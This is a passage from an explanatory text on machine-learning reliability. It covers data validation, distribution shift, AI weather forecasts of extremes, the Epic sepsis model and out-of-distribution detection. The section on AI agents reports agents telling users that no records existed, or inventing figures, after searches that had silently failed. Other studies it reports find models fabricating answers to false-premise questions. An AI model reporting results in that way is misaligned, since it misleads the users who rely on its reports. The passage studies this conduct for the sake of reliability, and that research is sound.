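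The first automated test detected the trouble at 11:31, but finding the cause took much longer. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, so the query returned a good file or a bad one depending on which part it ran on. The network recovered and failed again every few minutes, which looked more like an attack than an internal fault. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, also happened to go down. At 13:05, engineers switched two internal services to an older version of the proxy because it failed less severely. At 14:24 they stopped producing new files, and by 14:30 they had deployed a correct earlier file worldwide. The last services recovered at 17:06.

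Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes the repairs. A machine that cannot read a new file now keeps the last good one, and if it has none, it lets traffic through without a score. Configuration changes reach a small share of traffic first and reverse automatically if errors rise. The company traces this outage and another on 5 December 2025 to "code that assumed inputs would always be valid". The model may miss new bots while using an old file, but this is a minor drawback for a few hours.

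### Data validation

Checking individual values would not have caught the error in Cloudflare's file, because every row was valid on its own. Catching it required a check for duplicates or for an implausible number of rows. Engineers use several kinds of check together, and each misses some errors.

A schema check confirms that the expected columns are present and have the right types, so it would accept a glucose reading of 10 mmol/L in a column meant for mg/dL. A range check that allows 20 to 600 mg/dL would reject it. But a dangerously high 450 mg/dL is recorded as 25 in mmol/L, which the range check accepts as a very low reading in mg/dL, and the estimated risk falls from 99.99% to 3%. The range check therefore catches the unit error for most patients but misses it for some of the sickest. A check on the whole batch could catch the change from the drop in the median, unless only one laboratory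 in ten had changed its units.

Data unit tests combine such rules into a program that accepts or rejects each new batch. A rule might require at least 99% of a column's entries to be present. Writing rules for hundreds of columns is tedious, so tools such as Amazon's Deequ and Google's TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV) suggest them from a sample of past data.

*PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) illustrates the weakness of this approach with a fictitious travel company. One night a batch passes Deequ's test, but the program that emails discounts crashes because a completed booking has no email address. The next night the test rejects a batch over the country code "GER" and a rare guest category, both harmless. Engineers release the batch, and another program fails. Every booking has the same revenue, so the program divides by a standard deviation of zero and produces NaN. Whether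 a value is invalid depends on what the receiving program does with it, which a sample of data does not show.

PrismaDV has a language model read the program that will receive the data. The system finds the columns the program uses, lists the code's assumptions about them, and turns each assumption into a check. It drops any check that fails on the sample data. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) describes a demonstration version that lets engineers correct an assumption after the system has written its checks, then have it write new checks based on the correction.

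The researchers tested the system on 60 programs with 25 corrupted batches each. The corruption caused a failure in 673 of the 1,500 cases and was harmless in the other 827.

| Method | False alarms (of 827) | Misses (of 673) |
|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 693 | 113 |
| TFDV | 475 | 217 |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 276 | 140 |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 112 | 305 |

Deequ's alarms carry almost no information in this test, because it rejected 84% of the harmless batches and 83% of the harmful ones. PrismaDV does better, but the paper's headline comparison exaggerates the difference. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 77% for the GPT-5 version and 24% for Deequ, but these are for recognising safe batches. For catching harmful ones, the same counts give F1 scores of 64% and 58%, and the Gemini version does best of the four at 72%. The GPT-5 version misses 45%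 of harmful batches, which may be too many where failures have serious consequences. The rates may also differ on real data, because language models helped to write the test programs and the researchers injected the errors. Every batch contained some corruption, so false alarms should be rarer on clean data.

Validation of this kind looks for values that break a rule. Data that are valid but different from before call for monitoring instead.

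### Invalid arguments from AI agents

AI agents also produce data for other programs, such as the arguments of a search in an online database. If the service does not recognize an argument, the agent may receive no sign of the problem. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial directory of people for vice presidents at companies of a certain size. The service returned 28,417 people for the value "vp", but for "vice_president" it returned none and still reported success. In another query, it ignored a wrongly punctuated company-size range and returned 160,884 people, the same number as without the range.

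Li and colleagues then sent altered arguments to services from 27 vendors and scored 219 of the calls. Some services interpreted the altered value correctly. Among the remaining calls, all 111 that broke a rule listed in the service's machine-readable description produced an error message. When only the accompanying prose stated the rule, 44 of 61 calls failed silently. However, 110 of the 111 error messages came from a gateway that checked each call against the description before passing it on, so the comparison is less informative about the vendors than it seems. It does show that such a gateway can enforce only the rules that the description lists. Several of the researchers work for the gateway's operator, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

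Twelve language models attempted ordinary search tasks with these services. The description of a "department" field gave only one of at least eighteen accepted terms, "executive", as an example. All 88 attempts that the researchers could score failed. After they added the full list to the machine-readable description, none of 89 attempts failed. This result rests on a single field, and two other vendors produced no silent empty results. One of them caused a less visible error because its description offered "used or new" cars. All 23 scored requests for certified pre-owned cars became requests for used cars and returned plausible but wrong lists.

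The researchers also recorded what agents told users after an empty result. In 94 such cases, agents tried another value 11 times and never recovered any data. In 41% of cases they said no matching records existed, and in 12% they made up a figure. Repeating the search without the suspect filter would help distinguish an empty category from a misunderstood word, but the agent must not then present the unfiltered result as the answer. One model removed the filter and got 42.6 million rows.

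### Questions with missing or false premises

A question to a language model can also be invalid. It may break a formal rule, for example by asking for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. It may also omit a fact that the answer depends on, or assume something untrue. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) gives an example from metallurgy that falsely states that quenching is the same as tempering, then asks about enthalpy. Models tend to answer the enthalpy question without pointing out the error.

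Models often try to answer impossible questions even though their internal activations reflect the problem. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) tested 11 models on impossible mathematics and programming questions. A single direction in a model's activations, measured before it wrote anything, separated possible from impossible questions with an average ROC area of 0.94. This direction was almost unrelated to the one that governs refusals of harmful requests. Shifting the activations along the first direction changed whether models acknowledged the impossibility, which suggests that the information was available but had little effect on the answer.

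The finding may not extend to everyday questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used real questions from Reddit, half of them with false assumptions, and found only a moderate internal signal. Asking the model to check the premise helped little. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and flawed ones 0.84.

Training on problems that always have an answer makes models worse at handling problems with missing information. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took solvable problems and either removed one condition or made it vague, then rewarded models according to how they responded. A model asked how far a train travels in three hours would receive 1 point for asking for the speed, 0.6 for answering "3v, where v is the speed", 0.3 for declining, −0.3 for openly assuming a speed and −1 for silently inventing one.

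| Training of Qwen3-8B | Missing-premise score | Ordinary school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8 | 83.7% |
| Solvable problems only | 8.7 | 93.9% |
| Reward for "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0% |
| Reward for asking, conditioning or declining | 51.7 | 91.5% |

The last method keeps more of the gain in mathematics than rewarding "I don't know" alone. Its lead on missing premises is small, and the test grades answers by the same ranking that the training rewarded. Asking for a missing premise also helps only if somebody can supply it. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026), which trains models to stop and ask, notes that its simulated user always gives the correct premise, whereas real users may not know it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that giving a model retrieved documents can make it less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question is ambiguous.

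Models differ widely in how they handle questions with false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a language model built into consumer devices made up answers to 69% of 110 such questions, at least 42 percentage points more than any comparable small model tested. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that larger models all accepted nonsensical questions at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025. Late that year, Anthropic's Claude models began to challenge more than 70% of such questions.

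These figures come from BullshitBench, whose second version puts 100 nonsensical professional questions to over 80 models. Arena, a company that ranks models, concludes from the results that the ability depends on specific training choices, not on model size or amount of reasoning. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2* objects that the benchmark rewards flatly refusing to engage, so a model that notices the nonsense but replies more helpfully can score lower. One of the three grading models is also a Claude model.

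## Distribution shift

A model can also fail on data that contain no mistakes. If a hospital's patients become older, or a new disease arrives, a rule learned from earlier admissions may fit the new ones badly. The hospital's options depend on which part of the distribution has changed.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write p(x, y) for how often inputs x occur together with an outcome y. This splits in two ways:

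p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

p(x) is how common each kind of input is, and p(y | x) is how often each outcome occurs with a given input. In the other split, p(y) is how common each outcome is, and p(x | y) is how common each kind of input is among cases with a given outcome.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y \| x) | A care home opens nearby and the hospital admits more 85-year-olds, whose risk at given readings is the same as before |
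| Label shift | p(y) | p(x \| y) | An infection becomes rarer in summer, but those who have it show the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | p(y \| x) | Possibly p(x) | A new treatment makes patients with the same readings less likely to deteriorate |

Like concept shift, label shift changes p(y | x), since a patient with a cough is less likely to have influenza in July than in January. It counts as a separate kind because, unlike concept shift, it can be corrected using only one number, the new prevalence of influenza in this example.

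Real changes often combine several kinds of shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) describes models that predict electricity demand from the time, temperature and humidity, and that fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. Hotter summers are a covariate shift. Rooftop solar panels cause a concept shift, because grid demand is now lower on an equally hot afternoon. Tamang and colleagues also count new categories as a concept shift, as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs has to classify a fox.

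### A fall in prevalence

The clinic's test from the earlier example detects 90% of people with a condition and clears 95% of people without it. Suppose the condition becomes ten times rarer, and the clinic tests 10,000 people.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 1,000 | 100 |
| True positives | 900 | 90 |
| False positives | 450 | 495 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.95% |
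| Precision (share of positives that are right) | 67% | 15% |

Accuracy rises slightly because the test is right for 95% of healthy people but only 90% of people with the condition, and more of the people tested are now healthy. Precision falls sharply because there are fewer real cases to find and slightly more healthy people to flag by mistake. A clinic that monitored only accuracy would conclude that the test had improved.

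If the shift really is a label shift, the clinic can correct for it without any new diagnoses. The test flags 5.85% of people at the lower prevalence. With sensitivity s and specificity c, the share it flags is sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π), so

π = (share flagged − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1) = (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 1%

The clinic can then update its stated probabilities. A positive result used to mean odds of 2:1 that the patient had the condition. The odds before testing have fallen by a factor of 11, from 1:9 to 1:99, so the odds after a positive result are now 2:11, a probability of 15%.

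The correction depends on p(x | y) staying the same. If prevalence fell because the clinic began testing people without symptoms, the remaining cases are probably milder and the test will miss more of them. The formula would then underestimate prevalence, and the flagged share would not reveal the error.

### Shortcut learning

A model can rely on a pattern that predicts the label in its training data but has no stable connection to that label. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Shortcut learning is hard to notice because the shortcut works just as well on test records from the same source.

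In 2018 John Zech and colleagues examined distribution shift in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They used about 158,000 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the images from the other two sources. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an area under the ROC curve of 0.93 on new images from those two sources, but 0.82 on images from Indiana.

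Zech and colleagues then tested how much of the 0.93 area under the curve depended on signs of disease in the lungs. Another network identified which hospital system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, helped by details such as the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for disease, gave an area under the curve of 0.86. When the researchers artificially widened the difference in pneumonia rates between the two sources, results improved on those sources and got worse at Indiana.

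This shows that adding a second hospital's data can create a shortcut that neither hospital's data contained alone. The network may also have used other information, since 0.82 is well above chance.

### Reweighting old data

Under covariate shift, labelled records from the old distribution P can estimate the error rate under the new distribution Q. Hidetoshi Shimodaira set out the method, importance weighting, in 2000. It uses the same weights that restore the coverage of conformal prediction after such a shift:

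w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of its inputs under P and Q. The error rate under Q is then the weighted average of the errors under P:

R_Q(f) = average over P of w(x) · error(x)

Suppose a model is wrong for 2% of patients under 75 and 12% of older ones, and older patients make up 10% of the test records. Its measured error rate is 3%. If half of the new patients are older, reweighting the test records to match gives each younger patient a weight of 0.56 and each older patient a weight of 5, and the weighted error rate is 7%.

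As in conformal prediction, weighting cannot help with kinds of input missing from the old records, and the estimate becomes less precise when a few records receive much of the weight.

Developers can also use the weights in training to prioritize the kinds of input the model will receive. This helps most when the model is too simple to fit every group well. A large network can fit all its training records whatever their weights, and in 2019 Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton found that the effect of weighting on such networks fades as training continues.

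### A bound with a term nobody can check

Importance weighting assumes that p(y | x) has not changed. *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), by Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues, gives a bound that drops this assumption. For a model f from a family H of possible rules with yes-or-no outputs,

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + D + λ

D measures how much the inputs differ between P and Q. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. Estimating D takes only unlabelled inputs. λ is the lowest total error, R_P(g) + R_Q(g), that any single rule g in H achieves.

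To prove the bound, let g be that best rule. Whenever f is wrong under Q, either g is also wrong or the two disagree, so R_Q(f) is at most R_Q(g) plus their rate of disagreement under Q. That rate is at most D higher under Q than under P. Under P, f and g can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most R_P(f) + R_P(g). Combining these inequalities gives the bound. With R_P(f) = 4%, D = 10% and λ = 5%, the error rate under Q is at most 19%.

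λ contains R_Q(g), an error rate in the new setting, so calculating it requires labels from there. No amount of unlabelled data can replace them. Imagine two hospitals with identical inputs, so that D = 0. In one, the old rule is still perfect and λ is 0. In the other, every outcome has reversed. A rule with error e under P then has error 1 − e under Q, so λ is 1 and the old rule is always wrong. The inputs are the same in both cases, so an alarm that watches only inputs would stay silent in both. An operator who knows R_P(f) and D therefore has a guarantee only by assuming that some rule works in both places.

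D is also a problem because it can be large even when the trained model does well. A flexible family usually contains two rules that agree on everything under P but disagree on whatever is new under Q, and this disagreement makes D large.

### Forecasts of storms missing from training

Weather forecasting offers unusually good evidence on distribution shift because forecasts can be checked within days and compared with those of physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere rather than learning from past examples. AI weather models learn from ERA5, the European weather centre's hourly reconstruction of past weather. They predict the atmosphere's next state from its current one, typically six hours ahead, and feed each prediction back in to forecast further ahead. They now match or beat physics-based models on ordinary scores, but how well they handle weather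 unlike their training data is still an open question.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by deleting storms from the training data. They trained an AI model called FourCastNet on ERA5 data for 1979–2015, after removing every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5. It removed a quarter of the samples in total. As a control, they removed a random quarter of the samples but kept the strong storms. For two more versions, they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained five models on each of these four reduced datasets and five on the full data, for a total of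 25.

The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. One was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour within a day. In almost all of the 255 forecasts by models trained on the full data, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, the study's limit for Category 5, though about a day late. In all forecasts by the models trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for all five days. When these models started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, they forecast that it would weaken towards the range in that data.

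The control models did about as well as those with the full data, so losing a quarter of the samples did not cause the failure. All of these versions scored about the same on everyday global weather and weak cyclones, so a standard test would not have revealed that one of them could not forecast the most dangerous storms.

Some transfer between basins did occur, since models trained without one basin's strong storms still forecast intensification there. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, these models were about as good as a model trained on everything. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics remained in every training set but did not help the models forecast strong tropical storms, probably because different physical processes drive those systems.

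The experiment covers one model and one hazard. FourCastNet is older than the current leading models and takes less compute to train, which is why Sun and colleagues could train 25 versions. They conjecture that other models that learn in the same way share the limitation.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, took existing models and looked for weather outside the range of their training data. For each land location and calendar month, they treated the highest and lowest values from 1979 to 2017 as records. They found 162,751 record-breaking values for heat in 2020, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind, counting each location and time separately.

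Three AI weather models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, were tested against HRES, the European centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES over the whole year, but HRES was better at forecasting record-breaking weather at almost all lead times. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the previous record.

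Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, replied in October that the comparison was unfair. The AI models being compared had been trained to minimise squared error, which leads them to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 °C, and tomorrow has a 75% chance of reaching 38 °C and a 25% chance of reaching 42 °C. The average is 39 °C, so a model that forecasts it never predicts a record, and its forecast is three degrees too low on days that reach 42 °C. HRES is a single simulation, so it does not average outcomes.

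This explains why the AI models forecast too few records, but it explains less of the remaining gap than Wessel and colleagues suggest. A single simulation that forecast 38 or 42 °C with the right odds, independently of the outcome, would also be three degrees too low on average on the record days. Its mean squared error on those days would be 12, compared with 9 for a forecast of the average. If HRES had smaller errors on records, it either used better information or tended to forecast temperatures that were too high. Zhang and colleagues found that it forecast slightly too many heat records at short lead times.

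The choice of reference data accounts for much of the rest. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid in *Beyond the record*. For heat and cold records two days ahead, the three AI models beat HRES when forecasts were scored against ERA5, but lost to it when they were scored against the operational analysis from which HRES starts. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either reference.

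### Probabilistic forecasts of record heat

Newer AI weather models, like the physics-based centres, produce an ensemble, a set of possible futures. Wessel and colleagues compared two of Google's models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the European centre's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They tested that ensemble both with and without a standard statistical correction. A proper score such as the Brier score, averaged over all days, penalises both missed records and false alarms.

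| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The correction removes most of the difference in missed records, which means that much of the physics-based ensemble's problem was a bias that statistics can correct. The AI models kept their lead on the Brier score. They also led by 7–10% three days ahead when the researchers used 5,778 weather stations as the ground truth, though in that test they missed about half of the records. The results were mixed with ERA5 as the ground truth.

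Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year and found that their advantage over the physics-based ensemble in forecasting heat was larger above the old record. They compared forecasts made two days ahead, using a proper score for the part of the forecast above a threshold. The AI ensembles did 18–34% better with the threshold at the record and 55–62% better with it two local standard deviations higher. However, only 28 observations were that extreme, and most of the gain at the higher threshold came from days without such heat, because the physics-based ensemble predicted it about eight times too often. The results for wind were less consistent, and one small model did worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout.

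Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, used the same statistical method to convert each single forecast into probabilities. The converted forecasts from the older AI models GraphCast and FuXi were usually more informative about extremes than those from HRES, including at record thresholds. The researchers fitted the conversion to the same data they used to score the forecasts, so the results show how much information a forecast contains, but a forecaster could not count on extracting all of it in advance.

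### Better tracks, weaker winds

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) evaluated AI ensembles on the hazard that Sun and colleagues studied, using 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. They could score the tracks of 41 of the 2025 storms. For about 90% of these, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave the storm's true positions a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did. An operational version of GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, did so for 78%.

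Both AI models forecast peak winds that were too weak at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The AI models' storms still had a plausible structure, with stronger winds accompanying lower pressures almost as consistently as in the reference data (a rank correlation of −0.83 or −0.84, compared with −0.88).

The weakness may come from the training data. Both models learned mainly from ERA5, which underestimates the maximum winds of cyclones, before some further training on operational data. A model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would still forecast winds that are too weak. Better extrapolation would not fix this error, because it would come from the labels.

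### Whether the replies answer the removal experiment

None of these replies used a model retrained without the strongest events, so none repeats the test that FourCastNet failed. Their models' training data included Category 5 cyclones. Their heat records were also local, and a temperature that is new to London may be ordinary in Madrid. In Wessel and colleagues' study, some were not new to the model locally either, because the records ended in 2017 but WeatherNext 2 had trained on data up to 2021. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this by counting records up to 2021.

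The results are compatible because forecasting a local record is a different problem from forecasting weather stronger than anything of its kind on Earth in the training data. A global model can forecast a local record if it has seen similar weather elsewhere, as the models trained without one basin's storms did. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that two AI models forecast Dubai's 2024 downpour up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the largest in the region's training data. They probably could because similar storms had occurred in other regions. Wessel and colleagues accept the distinction, writing that their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation and that removal experiments are a separate line of evidence.

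A newer removal experiment had a more encouraging result. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, trained a model of Texas rainfall without 96 extreme storm sequences, including Hurricane Harvey. The model then generated 32 continuations from the start of each missing storm. For a typical storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak intensity. But the researchers had asked the model for an extreme storm, and a forecaster does not know in advance that a storm will be extreme. The experiment therefore shows that a model can generate a storm beyond its training range on request, which is easier than recognising that one is coming.

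Retraining one of the current ensembles without Category 3–5 cyclones would address the question directly. Until someone does this, the evidence supports using AI ensembles for heat, including record local temperatures, and keeping physics-based forecasts alongside them for the strongest storms and winds.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals take longer to learn whether a model's prediction was correct, and correctness is harder to define there. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had trained the model on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported areas under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

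Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test in 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. In 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, the model's area under the ROC curve was 0.63. At the cut-off the hospital used, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

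Distribution shift explains only part of this drop. Epic's labels relied on billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria, so the two groups were partly measuring different things. The model also used doctors' orders for antibiotics as an input, so its predictions sometimes relied on doctors having already recognised sepsis. In a 2024 study at Michigan, Fahad Kamran and colleagues found that the area under the curve was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and about the level of guessing for those made before treatment began.

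Other studies do show the effect of changed conditions. Wong and colleagues reported in another 2021 paper that when Covid-19 reached 24 American hospitals in 2020, the number of sepsis alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. Fever had become a sign of Covid-19 as well as of bacterial infection, and the University of Michigan switched the alerts off that April. Patrick Lyons and colleagues reported in 2023 that the area under the curve ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one network, and was lower where patients had more cancer and other illnesses.

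A poor predictor can still be useful if staff respond well to it. A randomised trial published in 2022 followed 598 emergency patients in Cleveland. They received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when doctors and pharmacists saw alerts from Epic's model, and 3.0 hours when they did not. Epic revised the model that year and began to recommend that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

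### What more training data cures

Larger and more varied training sets help most when they include kinds of input that would otherwise be unfamiliar to the model. In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP and an older network both had 76% accuracy on ImageNet's photographs, but on sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP's accuracy was 60% and the older network's was 25%.

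Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues later ran the equivalent of the storm experiment on images for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They removed sketches, paintings and other artistic images from a web-scale training set, and the resulting model lost much of its advantage on such images. The advantage had come largely from having seen sketches, and the many photographs in the training set could not replace them. FourCastNet likewise needed the quarter of its weather samples with the strong storms, though removing a random quarter made no difference.

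Adding more data of the same kind also repeats the same errors. A model trained on extra years of ERA5 will still not learn how strong cyclone winds are. Google DeepMind trained a dedicated cyclone model on 45 years of storm records as well as on global weather. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that it led all others on both track and intensity in the Atlantic and the Pacific that year. In the same season, the European centre's AI model forecast tracks excellently but showed no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The two models differ in other ways, so the storm records may not fully explain the difference. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by early September 2026, DeepMind's model was as accurate as the official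 forecasts on intensity.

Observations cannot provide training examples of events that have never happened. Sun and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both propose using physics-based simulations to generate storms and heatwaves beyond the historical record and adding them to the training data. The AI model would then depend on those simulations being accurate for conditions that nobody has measured.

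Concept shift is the hardest case because the data needed to correct for it do not exist before the change. Hospital records from before 2020 could not have prepared a sepsis model for how COVID-19 would change the link between fever and sepsis. Until a hospital had records of recent patients with confirmed diagnoses, it could only rely less on the model or switch it off.

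## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and falling accuracy

A hospital can only switch off a failing model in time if it notices the failure. It can look for single inputs unlike anything in the training data, for a change in the stream of inputs, or for a fall in accuracy. Each of these can occur without the others. One patient may have a disease missing from the training records while all the other patients are typical. A covariate shift may leave accuracy unchanged, and a concept shift may lower it even though the inputs look the same as before.

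### Scoring a single input

Most detectors of out-of-distribution inputs calculate a score from the model's own internal numbers. A classifier computes a number z_k (a logit) for each of its K classes and turns these numbers into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

The maximum softmax probability is the largest probability that the softmax function assigns to any class. For three classes with logits of 4, 1 and 0, it is 0.94. For logits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, it is 0.40, so a detector that flags values below 0.5 would mark the second input as unfamiliar.

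The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, the numbers in the layer just before the logits. From the training data, the developer calculates the average features μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary within a class. An input with features h gets the score

min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

where a high score means that the input is far from every class. The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation by how much that feature normally varies. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, independent of it, has a standard deviation of 10. An input that is 5 units from the class average scores 25 if it deviates in the first feature, but only 0.25 if it deviates in the second.

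Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then report how many unfamiliar ones pass. They also report the area under the ROC curve for telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained a network on one collection of aerial photographs and tested it on another. The area was 0.724 for the softmax score and 0.773 for the Mahalanobis distance. With either score, more than 80% of the photographs from the second collection passed.

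### The objection that the scores measure something else

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that neither score measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. The softmax score measures how unsure the model is about which known class to choose, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the input's features are. But a classifier learns only features that help separate its training classes, and these may not distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

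A network trained to sort photographs into airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two animals overlapped almost entirely. When used to detect the dogs as unfamiliar, the Mahalanobis distance had an ROC area of 0.537, hardly better than guessing.

Another experiment measured how much of the problem lies in the features. Li and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet's photographs and gave a simple classifier, the "oracle", features labelled as coming from familiar or unfamiliar images. A real detector does not have these labelled features. On the hardest collection of unfamiliar images, the oracle's error remained above 5% for the largest network they tested. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong because the oracle could only draw a linear boundary. A more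 complex detector might extract more from the same features, and one that used the original image would not depend on them.

Irrelevant features caused much of the remaining error. When the Mahalanobis distance used only the feature directions that best detected a given collection of unfamiliar images, its area under the ROC curve rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked for one collection made detection worse on others, so to choose the right directions, a developer would have to know in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

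The usual remedies have the same difficulty. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of unfamiliar objects. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. Training another network to make low-confidence predictions on a set of outliers reduced its accuracy on altered images of familiar kinds of object by more than 10%. Bayesian methods, which measure how much predictions differ between plausible versions of a model, became less useful as the training data grew, because the versions converged.

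Modelling the familiar data directly does not solve the problem either. Suppose familiar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags −2 and 2 as equally unusual and has an ROC area of 0.855, while flagging high values gives 0.921. However, that rule would do very badly if the unfamiliar inputs lay around −2, so the example does not count against modelling familiar data when nobody knows what unfamiliar inputs to expect.

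### Replies and later tests

Some apparent failures come from faulty tests, which partly answers Li and colleagues. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector with an ROC area of 0.326 on scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, had been in the training data, so the detector correctly treated it as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the area rose to 0.911. But Li and colleagues' wider objection still held. In 19 valid test settings, a classifier that had seen labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs reached areas of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it.

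Benchmarks can also make detectors look better than they are. According to *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), developers often tune a detector on part of an outlier collection and test it on the rest, so the detector can score well by recognising that collection. A sound test uses a collection that was not used to develop the detector.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 networks and found that detection of unfamiliar inputs was not generally better on more accurate networks. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark built from ImageNet's own validation images, found that when detectors were set to accept 95% of familiar images, every combination of supervised network and detector also accepted most unfamiliar ones. Models that link images to text can partly help, because an operator can describe in words what does not belong. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025),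 in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, cite an experiment in which one such model, CLIP, detected closely related unfamiliar classes with over 90% accuracy. However, CLIP had been given the names of those classes, so this method again requires knowing what to expect.

Narrow training data make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, even those that any person would reject. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) reports that 53% of handwritten digits were accepted as medical images. Information that identifies a picture as an X-ray does not help a network tell one disease from another, so training does not favour keeping it. The paper proves that an idealised form of training removes this information completely.

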